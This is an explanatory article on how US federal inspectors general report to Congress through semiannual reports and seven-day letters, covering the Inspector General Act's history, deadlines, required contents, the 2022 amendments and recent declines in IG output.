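# How inspectors general report to Congress: semiannual reports and seven-day letters

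## Inspectors general and whom they report to

An inspector general (IG) is an official who audits and investigates the US federal agency where they work. The Inspector General Act of 1978, which governs most IGs, sets out two formal ways for an IG to report to Congress. The semiannual report summarizes six months of the office's work. The seven-day letter is an urgent report on "particularly serious or flagrant" problems. The IG submits both to the agency head (the secretary, administrator or board at the top), who is subject to the IG's oversight and must forward them to Congress. The seven-day letter is named for the seven calendar days the agency head has to forward it.

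Every IG's office produces a semiannual report, but IGs almost never send the seven-day letter, even though large agencies run into serious trouble fairly often. The letter may still work as a threat, or IGs may have replaced it with something easier. Which explanation is right depends a good deal on how Congress designed the job.

### What an inspector general does

There were 70 IGs with a basis in federal law as of July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). They conduct audits, inspections and investigations, which differ mainly in breadth. The IG for the Department of Veterans Affairs has used all three to study how long veterans wait for care. An audit covered medical facilities across a regional network, an inspection covered a single health system in Alaska, and an investigation examined whether employees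 at a medical center in Salisbury, North Carolina, had manipulated wait times to meet scheduling goals.

To investigate, IGs can read the agency's records, subpoena documents from outside the government, question people under oath and hire their own staff. But they have almost no power to fix the problems they find. The law does not authorize them to take corrective action themselves (Congressional Research Service, 2005), and it forbids agencies to give them programs to run, because an IG who ran a program could hardly audit it impartially. The reporting routes matter so much because an IG who discovers a dangerous or wasteful program can't shut it down or dismiss the manager, and can only tell someone who has that authority.

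### Why Congress created the posts

Before 1978 most federal auditors and investigators worked for the people whose programs they examined. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Statutory Offices of Inspector General (Leadership and Resources)* (1981) traces the remedy, the inspector general, to a scandal at the Department of Agriculture. Over nearly ten years, several of the department's units had looked into parts of the dealings of Billie Sol Estes, a Texas businessman, but they barely communicated, and the department took no effective action until a newspaper exposed him. In 1962 the secretary, Orville Freeman, put auditing and investigation under a single inspector general who reported to him. Because Freeman had created the office by his own decision, a later secretary could undo it, and Earl Butz did in 1974.

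That same year a House subcommittee began examining the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), which ran about 300 programs costing more than $118 billion a year. HEW officials could not give the subcommittee an accurate count of them. The department's central investigative unit had ten investigators and a ten-year backlog of cases, and it needed approval from the secretary or undersecretary to open any investigation. In most of the units that dealt with fraud, staff reported to the officials who ran the programs under investigation, and those officials could hire and fire them. Congress responded in 1976 by establishing the first statutory IG, at HEW, and added a second when it created the Department of Energy in 1977.

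Hearings in 1977 found similar problems elsewhere. The Department of Transportation reported 116 separate audit and investigative units. The Department of Labor had six trained criminal investigators to look into irregularities in some $25 billion of annual spending. During one two-year period, the Department of Agriculture's general counsel's office held 24 possible fraud cases for more than six months, and one of them for more than two years, before sending them to the Justice Department. Some agencies testified that they voluntarily told Congress about serious problems, but the subcommittee found no agency with a formal procedure to ensure this.

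Auditors lacked independence, which the Senate committee behind the 1978 bill described as an "inherent conflict of interest", and Congress had no dependable way of learning what the auditors found. Putting a single independent official in charge of audits and investigations at least partly solved the first problem. The semiannual report and the seven-day letter were meant to solve the second.

According to *Statutory Offices of Inspector General* (Kaiser and Duffy, 1998), a review written for the Act's twentieth anniversary, the bill got its final push from another scandal, at the General Services Administration, which manages federal property and purchasing. All 12 agencies that were to receive IGs opposed the bill at first, as did the Justice Department and the White House budget office. The House passed it 388 to 6 and the Senate without dissent, and President Carter signed it on October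 12, 1978.

### From 12 offices to 70

The Inspector General Act of 1978 created IGs in six departments (Agriculture, Commerce, Housing and Urban Development, Interior, Labor and Transportation) and in six other agencies, including the Environmental Protection Agency and NASA. Counting the IGs at HEW and Energy and two later additions, there were 16 by 1981. The largest change came in 1988, when Congress extended the model to smaller bodies such as commissions, boards and government corporations. By 1998, nearly 60 federal organizations had an IG.

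The 1988 law also created a second kind of IG, the agency-appointed IG, who is chosen by the agency head and usually serves in a smaller body. The President nominates presidential IGs, who usually serve in departments or large agencies, and the Senate confirms them. The Congressional Research Service counts 35 of each kind. The 1978 Act covers 33 presidential and 30 agency-appointed IGs. Separate statutes cover the other two presidential IGs, who serve in intelligence agencies, and the other five agency-appointed IGs, who serve in bodies that belong to Congress, such as the Library of Congress.

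The difference between presidential and agency-appointed IGs matters most when an IG's report criticizes the head of the agency. Only the President can remove a presidential IG, so a cabinet secretary who dislikes a report can't dismiss the IG who wrote it. At an agency that appoints its own IG, the official who receives the report can generally also remove the IG. If a board or commission runs the agency, the IG has some protection, because two-thirds of the members must agree in writing to a removal. Presidential IGs under the Act also have their own line in the federal budget, while money for agency-appointed IGs is part of the agency's account, where it is easier to shift to other uses.

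For nearly all IGs, whoever wants to remove one must send Congress written reasons 30 days ahead, but this requirement does not let Congress veto the removal. Presidents have still removed IGs in groups. Ronald Reagan dismissed every incumbent on his first day in office in 1981, and Donald Trump removed more than a dozen in January 2025.

### The double reporting line

An IG reports to the agency head and must also give information to Congress. The current law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, places each IG under the "general supervision" of the agency head or, if the head delegates the task, the next officer in rank. No one else in the agency may supervise the IG. Even these two officials may not stop the IG from starting, carrying out or finishing an audit or investigation, or from issuing a subpoena.

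Kaiser and Duffy list the heads of the Defense, Treasury and Justice departments as officials who may block an IG's work to protect secrets, such as those involving ongoing criminal investigations, operational plans and intelligence. An agency head who does so must give the IG the reasons, and the IG must then pass them to specified committees of Congress.

IGs must also keep both the agency head and Congress "fully and currently informed" about fraud and other serious problems, recommend corrections, and report on whether the agency makes them. Under the bill that the House took up in early 1977, IGs would have sent their reports directly to Congress instead of through the agency head, without clearance from anyone, as the HEW law of 1976 already provided.

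The Justice Department's *Inspector General Legislation* (1977), a legal opinion for the Attorney General, called this unconstitutional. The department argued mainly that the President's constitutional executive power includes the right to supervise what executive officials tell Congress. An IG in the executive branch with an independent obligation to Congress would answer to two branches that might want different things. The department's lawyers wrote that such an IG would be "neither fish nor fowl". They also objected that the seven-day requirement could force agencies to disclose investigations still in progress. They wanted it deleted, or qualified so that the executive could claim privilege, meaning a right to withhold certain information from Congress. They argued that agency heads should send the reports to Congress and have power over their contents.

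Under the Act as passed, the agency head transmits both kinds of report, as the department wanted, but has no right to edit them. The head may attach comments, and the Congressional Research Service reads the law as requiring that the IG's own text go through unaltered. The department's constitutional worry was serious, and this was a reasonable compromise for routine reporting. It is more awkward for urgent seven-day letters, because the agency head who has to deliver the letter may be the person it embarrasses.

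IGs can also reach Congress outside the two reports. The U.S. Code requires them to keep Congress informed through those reports "and otherwise", which includes testifying at hearings, meeting members and their staff, and answering requests for information. Since 2016 they have also had to send any document that recommends corrective action to the agency head and directly to the committees responsible for the agency, and to post it online within three days of giving the agency the final version. IGs do not need the agency head to forward any of this, so an IG with an alarming finding can often tell Congress without writing a seven-day letter.

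How fully IGs must inform Congress is disputed. The U.S. Code provides that nothing in its chapter on IGs permits anyone to withhold information from Congress, except for tax records. Yet the Justice Department (1989) concluded that the reporting requirements do not oblige IGs to give Congress confidential information about open criminal investigations, and that IGs must decline such requests in all but extraordinary circumstances. The two positions are formally compatible because the statute only rules out using the chapter itself as a reason to withhold information, while the department relied on executive privilege and long practice, which come from outside it.

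The IG who served under Donna Shalala, then secretary of health and human services, told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Oversight of Inspector General Act* (1998) hearing that the law demands a "difficult balancing act". An IG should be a senior adviser to the secretary on waste and fraud, but must also stay independent enough to criticize the secretary's programs. *The identity crisis threatening federal watchdogs* (Lerner, 2026), a November 2026 commentary in the trade publication Government Executive, still described IGs as caught between the priorities of the executive branch and the independence that the statute gives them.

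### The committees that receive the reports

The Act directs agency heads to send both kinds of report to the "appropriate committees or subcommittees" of Congress. A 2022 amendment, set out in the notes to the U.S. Code, defines a nearly identical phrase. The definition covers the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs and the House Committee on Oversight and Reform, which oversee the government as a whole, and any other relevant committee with jurisdiction. For the inspector general at the Department of Agriculture, that would include the agriculture committees.

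These committees have leverage that IGs lack. They can call officials to a public hearing and subpoena witnesses and documents. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court treated this power to investigate as inherent in lawmaking and said it extends to exposing corruption, inefficiency or waste in federal departments.

Four months after Reagan dismissed the inspectors general, all 16 posts were still vacant and the White House had sent the Senate only three nominations. A subcommittee of the House Committee on Government Operations then scheduled a hearing on the matter, and the White House sent 12 more nominations within three weeks. The timing suggests that the hearing helped, though it may not have been the only cause.

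Committees also influence IGs' funding and the law, usually more slowly. In 1981 the same committee found that the IG's office at the Environmental Protection Agency had ten investigators to cover 12,000 water pollution grants worth $29 billion. It recommended that the White House request separate, visible appropriations for IGs, so that agencies could not quietly underfund them. In 1988 Congress required separate accounts for presidential IGs. The President's budget must now also show both what most IGs originally requested and what the President proposes to give them. If an IG says the proposed amount would "substantially inhibit" the office's work, the budget must include the IG's comments.

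The committees decide what to do with a report. The Act's reporting provisions specify when the IG must write a report and when the agency head must forward it, but they set no deadline for a committee to read it, reply or hold a hearing. A committee also cannot order an agency to adopt a recommendation; Congress would have to pass a law or attach conditions to the agency's funding. The effect of an IG's warning therefore depends largely on how much interest a chairman or senior member takes in it.

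## The semiannual report, from audit findings to Congress

The semiannual report is the one document that IGs must send to Congress on a fixed schedule, even when they have found no serious problems. It summarizes the office's work and lists earlier recommendations that the agency still hasn't carried out. Reporting every six months suits that kind of record but is much too slow for an emergency.

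### Up to eight months from finding to committee

Each report covers half of the federal fiscal year, which begins on October 1, so the reporting periods end on March 31 and September 30. Under the U.S. Code, the IG must give the report to the agency head by April 30 or October 31. The agency head then has 30 days to send it, unaltered, to the congressional committees, along with their own report. Within 60 days of sending the reports, the agency head must make both available to the public.

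Suppose auditors find on October 1 that a program has been paying some of its contractors twice. If everyone takes all the time the law allows, the IG delivers the report on April 30 and the committees receive it on May 30, 241 days after the discovery. If the auditors find it on March 31 instead, the wait is 60 days.

| Date of finding | IG delivers by | Congress receives by | Longest wait for Congress | Public can have it by |
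|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1 | April 30 | May 30 | 241 days | July 29 |
| March 31 | April 30 | May 30 | 60 days | July 29 |
| April 1 | October 31 | November 30 | 243 days | January 29 |
| September 30 | October 31 | November 30 | 61 days | January 29 |

Of the 241 days, 181 pass before the six-month reporting period ends. The IG's office then has 30 days to write the report, and the agency head has another 30 to forward it to Congress. Even if the agency head forwarded the report the day it arrived, Congress could still wait up to 211 days, because most of the delay comes from reporting findings only twice a year.

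IGs can release findings before the semiannual report comes out. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), which covers October 2025 through March 2026, includes a review of how the FBI searches communications collected under a foreign surveillance law. The office had posted that review on its website on October 2, 2025, but a committee that relied on the semiannual report alone might not have learned of it until 240 days later.

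### What the report must contain

Each semiannual report must describe "significant problems, abuses, and deficiencies" in the agency's programs and the IG's recommendations for fixing them. The law does not define "significant", so the IG decides what qualifies. The IG must also identify every recommendation made before the six-month reporting period that the agency has not finished carrying out, and the potential savings from each.

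Several items concern money. A questioned cost is spending that auditors challenge because it may have violated a law, contract or grant agreement, lacked documentation at the time of the audit, or was unnecessary or unreasonable. Under the law, a cost questioned for missing documents is also an unsupported cost. For example, the Justice Department's IG audited two federal grants for compensating crime victims in Maryland and questioned $151,603, including $4,400 in unsupported payments to victims.

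A questioned cost reflects only the auditors' view. It becomes a disallowed cost if the agency's management agrees that the government should not have paid it. IGs separately count "funds to be put to better use", money the agency could save or redirect by following a recommendation.

An agency responds to an audit in two stages. The management decision is its formal answer to the findings, including what it plans to do about them. Final action is the completion of those plans. If management decides that no action is needed, the law treats that decision as final action. An agency can therefore reach final action on a recommendation by rejecting it, so a shrinking list of unfinished work doesn't prove that the agency fixed more problems.

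A 1994 law set deadlines for both stages. The agency head must make a decision on every finding within six months of an IG's audit report and complete final action within 12 months. If the agency misses the 12-month deadline, the IG must list the matter in every semiannual report until the agency finishes. The law sets no penalty for missing the deadline, so the repeated listing is the main pressure on the agency.

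The report also covers misconduct by senior officials. This category starts at GS-15, the top grade of the main civil service pay scale, and at colonel or Navy captain in the armed forces. When an investigation substantiates allegations against a senior official, the IG must describe the facts, the outcome and any referral to the Justice Department for prosecution. The IG names the official only if the IG's office has already made the name public.

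These entries can be quite minor. The IG at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency that works for Congress, reports under a separate statute, but its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) has similar entries. The report describes eight closed cases involving senior employees, six of whom had emailed sensitive documents without password protection. GAO reprimanded one of the eight and counseled the others.

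The IG must also describe in the report any retaliation against a whistleblower, with information about the official responsible and any consequences the agency imposed. The IG must describe any attempt by the agency to interfere with the office's independence as well. This includes budget constraints designed to limit the office's work, resistance to its oversight, and refusals or long delays in providing information, along with the agency's justification.

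An agency head may therefore have to send Congress an account of how their own agency obstructed the IG, though in many half-years there is nothing to report. The Justice Department's IG had no retaliation or interference to report for the period ending in March 2026, and GAO's IG said that GAO had not tried to interfere.

### What changed in December 2022

The main text of the U.S. Code still has an outdated list of 22 items that the semiannual report must contain. On December 23, 2022, Congress replaced the first 12 with six new ones and renumbered the other ten, leaving 16. Four days later, it enacted a separate law that moved the Inspector General Act into title 5 of the Code, using the wording in force in October 2021. The restated text therefore leaves out those amendments, which the Code prints in a note after the section.

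The note is easy to miss. The Congressional Research Service, in its August 2026 edition, still uses a phrase from one of the deleted items as an example of the report's contents. The Justice Department's IG follows the newer list, and an index at the back of its report matches each of the 16 items to the pages that cover it.

The amendments require IGs to identify all unfinished recommendations described in earlier semiannual reports, rather than only the "significant" ones. IGs must also summarize each report they made to the agency head about a refusal to provide information or assistance. They may link to material that is already online instead of repeating it.

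Congress also removed some useful requirements. Under the old list, if an agency had made no decision on an audit from before the six-month reporting period, the IG had to explain why and give a desired timetable for a decision. The IG also had to report any significant management decision they disagreed with. The new list requires information about management decisions on earlier reports, but not the IG's view of whether those decisions were right. The list is a minimum, so an IG can still report a disagreement, but readers can no longer assume that an IG who reports none accepts the agency's position.

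### The agency head's companion report

Besides any comments, the agency head's report must contain tables showing what management decided about the IG's reports and how much of the resulting work is complete. It must also explain why the agency has not yet taken final action on older audits. The agency head can leave out audits on which management made its decision within the past year, those under formal appeal, and those for which the agency is seeking a change in the law. If the agency reached a settlement with an official whom the IG found to have retaliated against a whistleblower, the agency head must disclose the settlement, even if it is confidential.

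The Justice Department's *The Attorney General's Semiannual Management Report to Congress* (2026), dated May 28, covers the same half-year as the IG's report. The department began the period with $88,909 in disallowed costs still to settle, and management agreed to disallow another $710,805. The department recovered $342,870, which left $456,844 outstanding across six IG reports. Department components closed 50 recommendations from audits that had been open for more than a year.

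The oldest audit on its list dates from January 2017 and concerns a program that funds tribal justice buildings. By March 2026, more than eight years after the statutory deadline for completing all 12 recommendations, the department had completed 11. Without a recurring list, the last recommendation could easily be forgotten, especially after the officials who dealt with the audit had moved on.

The explanations are less impressive because few give any reason why the remaining work has taken so long, which the law asks the agency head to explain. Almost every entry gives the number of completed recommendations, describes some of the work done, and adds that the department plans to finish in fiscal 2026. A committee can see that an item is late, but it would have to ask the department why.

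### Looking for an unresolved dispute

A committee staff member who wants to know where the Justice Department and its IG still disagree would naturally start with the index at the back of the IG's report. The index lists "Nothing to Report" for management decisions on earlier reports. The next place to look is unfinished recommendations, which the index places on pages 39 and 40.

Page 39 gives a total of 565 open recommendations as of March 31, 2026. The office classed 456 of them as resolved and five as unresolved. Another 100 were on hold or pending with the IG's office, and the department's response to the last four was not yet due. In government auditing, "resolved" generally means that the auditors and the agency agree on what the agency will do, so a resolved recommendation can still be open. A footnote refers readers to the glossary for definitions of these categories, but the glossary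 doesn't include them.

The five unresolved recommendations are the best place to look for a dispute. The report does not identify them, so the staff member has to follow a link to the IG's online list to find them. That public list leaves out recommendations that the department has determined to be classified or too sensitive to release. The staff member also has to know in advance to look for the word "unresolved."

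The IG's office associates its open recommendations with just over $126 million that the department could put to better use, but the table for such recommendations in the Attorney General's report shows zero throughout. Both can be correct, because the Attorney General's table includes only amounts that management has agreed to in a final decision. The two figures together suggest that management has not formally agreed to any of the $126 million. It may disagree with the IG, or it may not have decided yet, and the staff member would have to ask which.

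The Justice Department IG's open recommendations involve about $78 million in questioned costs, but that figure is a poor estimate of how much money the department has misspent. The Attorney General lists less than half a million dollars in outstanding disallowed costs. The department says it has historically been able to document most of the spending that the IG questions, after which it treats the costs as allowable.

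The three open recommendations that the IG's office considers its highest priorities are easier to find, because its report prints them. One, from October 2021, was for the Bureau of Prisons to write a plan for moving to a fully digital security camera system. Another, from May 2023, was for the bureau to develop a reliable way to calculate how many staff its prisons need.

The oldest recommendation came from the IG's July 2021 investigation of how the FBI handled sexual abuse allegations against Lawrence Nassar, a former doctor for USA Gymnastics. The IG wanted the FBI to define more precisely when its employees must alert state and local authorities to possible crimes against children. The office closed the recommendation on April 23, 2026, after the FBI took corrective action. It is hard to tell how much the priority listing contributed, but it gave Congress a specific question to keep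 asking.

The same search takes a minute in a small office's report. GAO's IG began the half-year with two open audit recommendations, both about the fees GAO pays to move data out of cloud systems. One table gives the text of each recommendation, what GAO had done about it, and whether it was open or closed.

### Whether anyone finds it useful

GAO examined semiannual reports twice in 1999, and the two studies remain the most direct evidence of what the reports' writers and readers think of them. For *Inspectors General* (1999), published in January, GAO sent anonymous questionnaires to 57 IGs and received 56 replies. Thirty-five wanted to report once a year. Eight suggested substituting another document, such as their agency's annual performance report, and only one wanted to abolish the report.

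The IGs complained most about the financial tables. Fifty-seven percent wanted to change the tables on funds that agencies could put to better use, and 55 percent the tables on questioned costs. In 2022, Congress stopped requiring IGs to include either set of tables, although they must still give the dollar values for each individual report.

Presidentially appointed IGs thought the report was at least moderately useful to Congress, the White House budget office, agency heads and program managers. Agency-appointed IGs rated its usefulness higher for each of these groups except program managers. IGs are not neutral judges of their own reports, and GAO did not independently verify their responses.

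GAO's August study, also titled *Inspectors General* (1999), is more informative because GAO read the reports and questioned the people who received them. GAO examined 112 semiannual reports and found that 102, or about 91 percent, covered all 12 areas the law then required.

A report could comply with the list and still leave out important problems. In its study, published about four months before 2000, GAO also checked whether the reports discussed government-wide problems. Of the 52 reports by presidential IGs, 38 discussed information technology, but far fewer covered computer security or the year 2000 problem, the risk that older software would misread dates after 1999. Of the 60 reports by agency-appointed IGs, 26 discussed information technology, and relatively few mentioned the other two subjects.

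Congressional staff mostly found the reports useful, particularly for preparing hearings, and were content to receive them twice a year. They wanted more about the underlying problems at each agency and about whether management was carrying out the IG's recommendations. Agency managers were much less enthusiastic, complaining that the reports covered all the work of the previous six months, which made it hard to pick out the most significant issues. Government Executive's *IGs set oversight priorities* (1999) quotes GAO's finding that managers thought the reports offered no "new information or perspectives". Managers would have preferred a discussion of the top ten issues, with a course of action for each.

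The managers' complaint that the reports contain little new is fairly weak. Managers receive the individual audits as IGs finish them, months before the summary, but the summary is mainly for Congress, and a staff member preparing a hearing may not have followed those audits. The complaint about volume is stronger because it affects both groups. The Justice Department's latest report gives a paragraph to an audit of $188,000 in grants to a disability rights group in Vermont, and another to an audit of a Washington grant recipient that led to no recommendations. The same report contains important findings about the FBI and the federal prisons.

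IGs now have other ways to set priorities. The Justice Department's IG has published an annual list of the department's top management challenges since 1998, and the latest has six entries. An annual report would have saved the offices some work, but Congress would have waited longer for findings. Under the same deadlines, a finding made on the first day of the year could have taken about 14 months to arrive. Congress kept the six-month schedule in 2022, and it has required reports every three months from the special IGs it has created to oversee temporary programs, such as the reconstruction of Afghanistan.

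### Fewer audits and later reports since 2025

Because all IGs report on the same schedule and under the same headings, outsiders can use the reports to track the IGs themselves. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies how the federal government works, did this in *Oversight diminished* (July 2026). It compared IG offices in cabinet departments during the half-year ending in March 2026 with their averages for 2020 to 2024. The average office issued 15 percent fewer audit reports and 25 percent fewer investigative reports.

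The changes varied widely by department. IGs at eleven departments issued fewer audit reports than before, and IGs at two issued more. The number fell by 66 percent at the Department of Education. The largest drop in investigative reports, 59 percent, was at the Department of Housing and Urban Development.

The Partnership connects the decline with the loss of staff. By the end of May 2026, the average cabinet department's IG office was 19 percent smaller than in December 2024. The three offices that had lost the largest share of their staff also had the steepest falls in investigative reports:

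| Department | Change in IG staff | Change in investigative reports |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | −31% | −55% |
| Education | −28% | −54% |
| Housing and Urban Development | −25% | −59% |

Given this pattern, staff cuts plausibly caused much of the decline in investigations, which IGs can postpone more freely than audits required by law. But a 43-day government shutdown in October and November 2025 took up nearly a quarter of the half-year. The Partnership allows for the shutdown when it discusses late reports, but the shutdown probably reduced the number of audits and investigations too. Counting reports also gives a review of one facility the same weight as a review of an entire department. The second half of fiscal 2026, which ended in September, should be a better test of how much output has fallen permanently.

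The reports also took longer to appear. Those for the half-year ending in September 2025 became public an average of 106 days after the period ended, compared with 53 days from 2020 to 2024. Both averages are within the roughly 120 days the law allows, but in the earlier years the public usually had the reports before they were due to Congress. According to the Partnership for Public Service, release times returned to normal for most departments in the following half-year, although the Department of Health and Human Services took 101 days.

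The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was the main exception. The DHS IG's report for the half-year ending in September 2025 took nine months to reach the public, about five months longer than the law allows. The IG's office said government shutdowns had delayed the report's preparation. The next report was due to be public by July 29, 2026, but had not appeared by mid-August.

A publication date alone does not show whether the IG finished late or the agency head held on to the report. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *From the Desk of Inspector General* (2025) gives both dates for an earlier DHS report. The IG submitted it to the department on October 31, 2024, the last permitted day, and the department sent it to Congress on January 16, 2025, taking 77 days instead of the 30 allowed. By then, a finding from the first day of the half-year the report covered was 290 days old.

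The late report summarized the department's delays and refusals in giving the IG information, including 16 instances that had directly affected the office's work. The dates don't show why the department was late, but they show that an agency can delay Congress's formal notice of a complaint about itself. The IG has also made such complaints outside the semiannual report. In a later letter to congressional committees, the DHS Office of Inspector General described an "inherent obligation" to tell them when the department hinders its work.

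## The seven-day letter, step by step

A finding can take eight months to reach Congress in a semiannual report, even when everyone meets the deadlines. The seven-day letter is a faster route for the worst problems. An IG who becomes aware of "particularly serious or flagrant problems, abuses, or deficiencies" in how the agency runs its programs and operations must report them immediately to the agency head. The agency head must then send the report to the appropriate congressional committees within seven calendar days, along with any comments. This rule began as section 5(d) of the Inspector General Act of 1978 and is now section 405(e) of title 5 of the U.S. Code.

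Those two sentences leave a great deal to the judgment of the IG and the agency head.

### When the IG has to write

The duty belongs to the IG personally. An auditor who uncovers a dangerous problem has to persuade the IG to write to the agency head, whose seven days do not begin until the IG does so. The seven-day rule in the 1976 law that created the IG at HEW was stricter on this point. It applied whenever the IG's "Office" became aware of a problem, and it gave the deputy and assistant IGs particular responsibility for telling the IG. The 1978 Act refers only to what the IG knows, so the duty does not arise if staff never tell the IG about a problem.

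The duty starts when the IG "becomes aware" of the problem, even if an audit or investigation is unfinished. How sure the IG has to be is less clear. Another provision in the same chapter of the U.S. Code requires IGs to report to the Attorney General "expeditiously" when they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that someone has broken federal criminal law. The different wording is weak support for arguing that awareness requires more than reasonable grounds and that an IG can therefore wait for firmer evidence. The report has to be immediate, and an audit can take months to confirm a finding.

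The IG must report to the agency head "immediately", but the Act sets no number of days for this step. The seven-day limit covers only the agency head's part, so an IG who spends three weeks checking facts and drafting the letter hasn't missed a fixed deadline. The Act also doesn't specify when the seven days start. It gives the agency head 30 days "after receipt" to forward a semiannual report, but the seven-day rule lacks that phrase. The natural reading is that the seven days start when the agency head receives the letter. The HEW law supports this reading because it counted the seven days from the report to the secretary. Weekends and holidays count, so an agency head who receives a letter on the Wednesday before Thanksgiving must forward it by the following Wednesday.

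### How bad the problem must be

Congress did not define "serious" or "flagrant". The section of the U.S. Code that contains the seven-day rule defines seven terms, but six concern audits and money and the other is "senior Government employee". Congress was more specific about audits of government contractors, which IGs must list in an annex to the semiannual report. Findings from these audits count as significant if they involve more than $10 million in unsupported, questioned or disallowed costs, or if the IG considers them significant for another reason.

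The threshold for a seven-day letter is best understood by comparing it with the wording of the IG's other duties. The semiannual report must cover "significant" problems, and the general duty to keep Congress informed extends to fraud and "other serious problems". A seven-day letter is required only when a problem is "particularly serious or flagrant", so an IG can find a problem serious without having to send one.

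A problem can be either particularly serious or flagrant, which makes the threshold a little easier to meet. A software fault that sends thousands of disability payments to the wrong accounts could be particularly serious even if nobody behaved badly. A senior official who openly orders staff to shred records could be committing a flagrant abuse even if little money is at stake. In either case, the problem must relate to how the agency runs its programs and operations, so a hurricane would not qualify, though an agency's failure to prepare for one might.

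A fixed dollar amount would have been easier to apply, but it would have excluded many safety problems and abuses of power. Under a vague standard, however, an IG who wants to avoid a confrontation can nearly always decide that a problem falls just short, and a committee that disagrees has no definition to cite.

### What the agency head may change

The Act requires the agency head to "transmit" the letter and does not mention editing. The rule against editing is clearest in the Senate committee's 1978 report on the bill. According to that report, the agency head has "no general authority or right to delete or alter" parts of a seven-day letter (quoted in the Justice Department's *Congressional Requests for Information from Inspectors General Concerning Open Criminal Investigations*, 1989).

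The word "general" allows exceptions. The committee recognized that an IG might, by accident or on purpose, include material that the law protects even from Congress. Its examples came from the Justice Department, which worried about the identities of informants and the privacy of people under investigation. In such rare cases, the agency head could delete the material. The committee expected the agency head's comments to describe the deleted material to Congress and explain why it was removed.

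The committee spelled this out for semiannual reports, and the Justice Department inferred that it also applies to seven-day letters. The inference is sound, because the committee linked its rule for the letters to its rule for semiannual reports. But the exception is risky when the official who decides what to delete is also the one criticized in the letter. The description of the missing material is a safeguard, since a committee that knows about a deletion can ask the IG about it. However, the requirement to describe it comes from a committee report, which does not bind an agency head as the Act does.

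The agency head's comments can be any length and can dispute the IG's facts. The Act gives the IG no right to respond to them before the package goes to Congress, so a committee may receive the accusation and a polished rebuttal on the same day.

### Why the letter goes through the agency head

At HEW, the IG reported immediately to the secretary and then, within seven days, directly to the committees. The 1977 law that created the Department of Energy set the same procedure for its IG. In February 1977, Representatives L. H. Fountain and Jack Brooks introduced a bill, modeled on the HEW law, to create IGs at 11 more agencies.

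The Justice Department raised its constitutional objection within three weeks. Its lawyers argued that the President may supervise what executive officials tell Congress, citing *Myers v. United States* (a 1926 Supreme Court decision about the power to remove officials) and a 1963 Court of Claims decision.

The lawyers also objected more broadly that continuous oversight of agencies was not a proper legislative function. They conceded that Congress had passed many laws with similar requirements, which makes this objection hard to take very seriously. They also could not draw on experience with direct reporting at HEW, because the President had not yet appointed an IG there.

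Direct reporting also had critics outside the executive branch, including GAO, which works for Congress. In late December, GAO (1977) welcomed a White House budget office proposal to remove the sections of the bill under which IGs would report directly to Congress without the agency head's review or comment.

The department also worried that reports would expose investigations still in progress. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Legislation to establish offices of Inspector General, H.R. 8588* (1978) contains a subcommittee's hearings on the bill from that June and July. John Keeney, the acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, testified that prosecutors mainly feared premature publicity. He thought sufficiently general summaries could protect investigations and still give Congress what it needed. He left the constitutional question to colleagues who testified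 the next day.

The full committee also favored general summaries. Its report gave the example of an IG at the housing department who tells Congress that the office has referred 230 fraud cases for prosecution, without naming suspects. A general summary works well for a six-month total but is harder to write in a letter about one flagrant case, where even a vague description may reveal who is under investigation.

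The Senate's substitute bill was the compromise, and it became the Act after the House accepted it. It included the forwarding step that the Justice Department wanted, but not the reference to executive privilege that the department had sought in the seven-day rule. The committee's report instead preserved the President's opportunity to claim privilege and left the executive branch and Congress to resolve disputes about it case by case.

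If the agency head meets the deadline, Congress gets the report no later under the compromise than it would have under the HEW law, which also allowed seven days between telling the secretary and telling the committees. But under the Act an agency head can stop the letter by not sending it, whereas the HEW secretary could not have stopped the IG's report by doing nothing.

### What the Act leaves out

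The Act sets no penalty for an agency head who forwards the letter late or not at all. It also gives the IG no explicit right to send the letter directly to Congress if the agency head refuses. By contrast, according to Kaiser and Duffy, a 1998 law lets intelligence employees take certain complaints directly to the intelligence committees if the IG fails to pass them on accurately.

An IG whose letter is held up can still telephone or brief the committees under the general duty to keep Congress informed, which dates from the original Act, *Public Law 95-452* (1978). But that duty is less explicit than a right to deliver the letter directly would be.

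The 2016 requirement may offer a better way to bypass the agency head. IGs must send documents that recommend corrective action directly to the responsible committees and post them online within three days, with no exception for seven-day letters. If an IG's letter recommended closing a contaminated hospital ward, the IG would apparently have to send it directly to those committees and publish it by day 3, four days before the agency head's deadline. The IG would have to omit from the online version anything the law bars from public disclosure.

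This reading follows from the wording of the U.S. Code, and it would make the forwarding step largely redundant for any letter that contains a recommendation. It doesn't help an IG who knows that something is badly wrong but doesn't yet know what the agency should do about it. IGs are often in that position early in an investigation, when an urgent warning is most useful.

A letter without recommendations can remain private indefinitely. The Act sets a deadline for making semiannual reports public, but not for seven-day letters, and IGs do not have to disclose that they sent one. Keeney told the U.S. Senate subcommittee that he expected semiannual reports to summarize the IG's immediate reports to the agency head. But the current list of required contents does not include seven-day letters, so readers can't rely on semiannual reports to count them.

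Not every letter should be published in full. The Act does not authorize the public release of classified information, information that another law protects, or details of an open criminal investigation that are not in a public record. But Congress could have required IGs to publish the date and general subject of each letter, which would usually reveal little of this information.

### The disclosure clause

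Congress has stronger rights to information than the public does, because under the disclosure clause in the U.S. Code, no one can use the chapter on IGs as a reason to withhold information from Congress. The clause makes an exception for tax records under section 6103(f) of the tax code, which governs when congressional committees can see tax returns.

The Act's limits on public disclosure do not allow an agency head to withhold a seven-day letter from Congress, even if the letter discusses a criminal investigation. Under the clause, those limits apply only to disclosure to the public. The clause does not override a claim of executive privilege, which rests on the Constitution.

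The same section also bars an IG's office from giving Congress information that reveals a whistleblower's identity unless the whistleblower consents. The clause does not mention this limit and, read literally, seems to conflict with it, but the limit is more specific and would presumably prevail. An IG who learns of a flagrant abuse from an employee may therefore have to write the letter without details that would identify the employee, even if those details would make the account more convincing.

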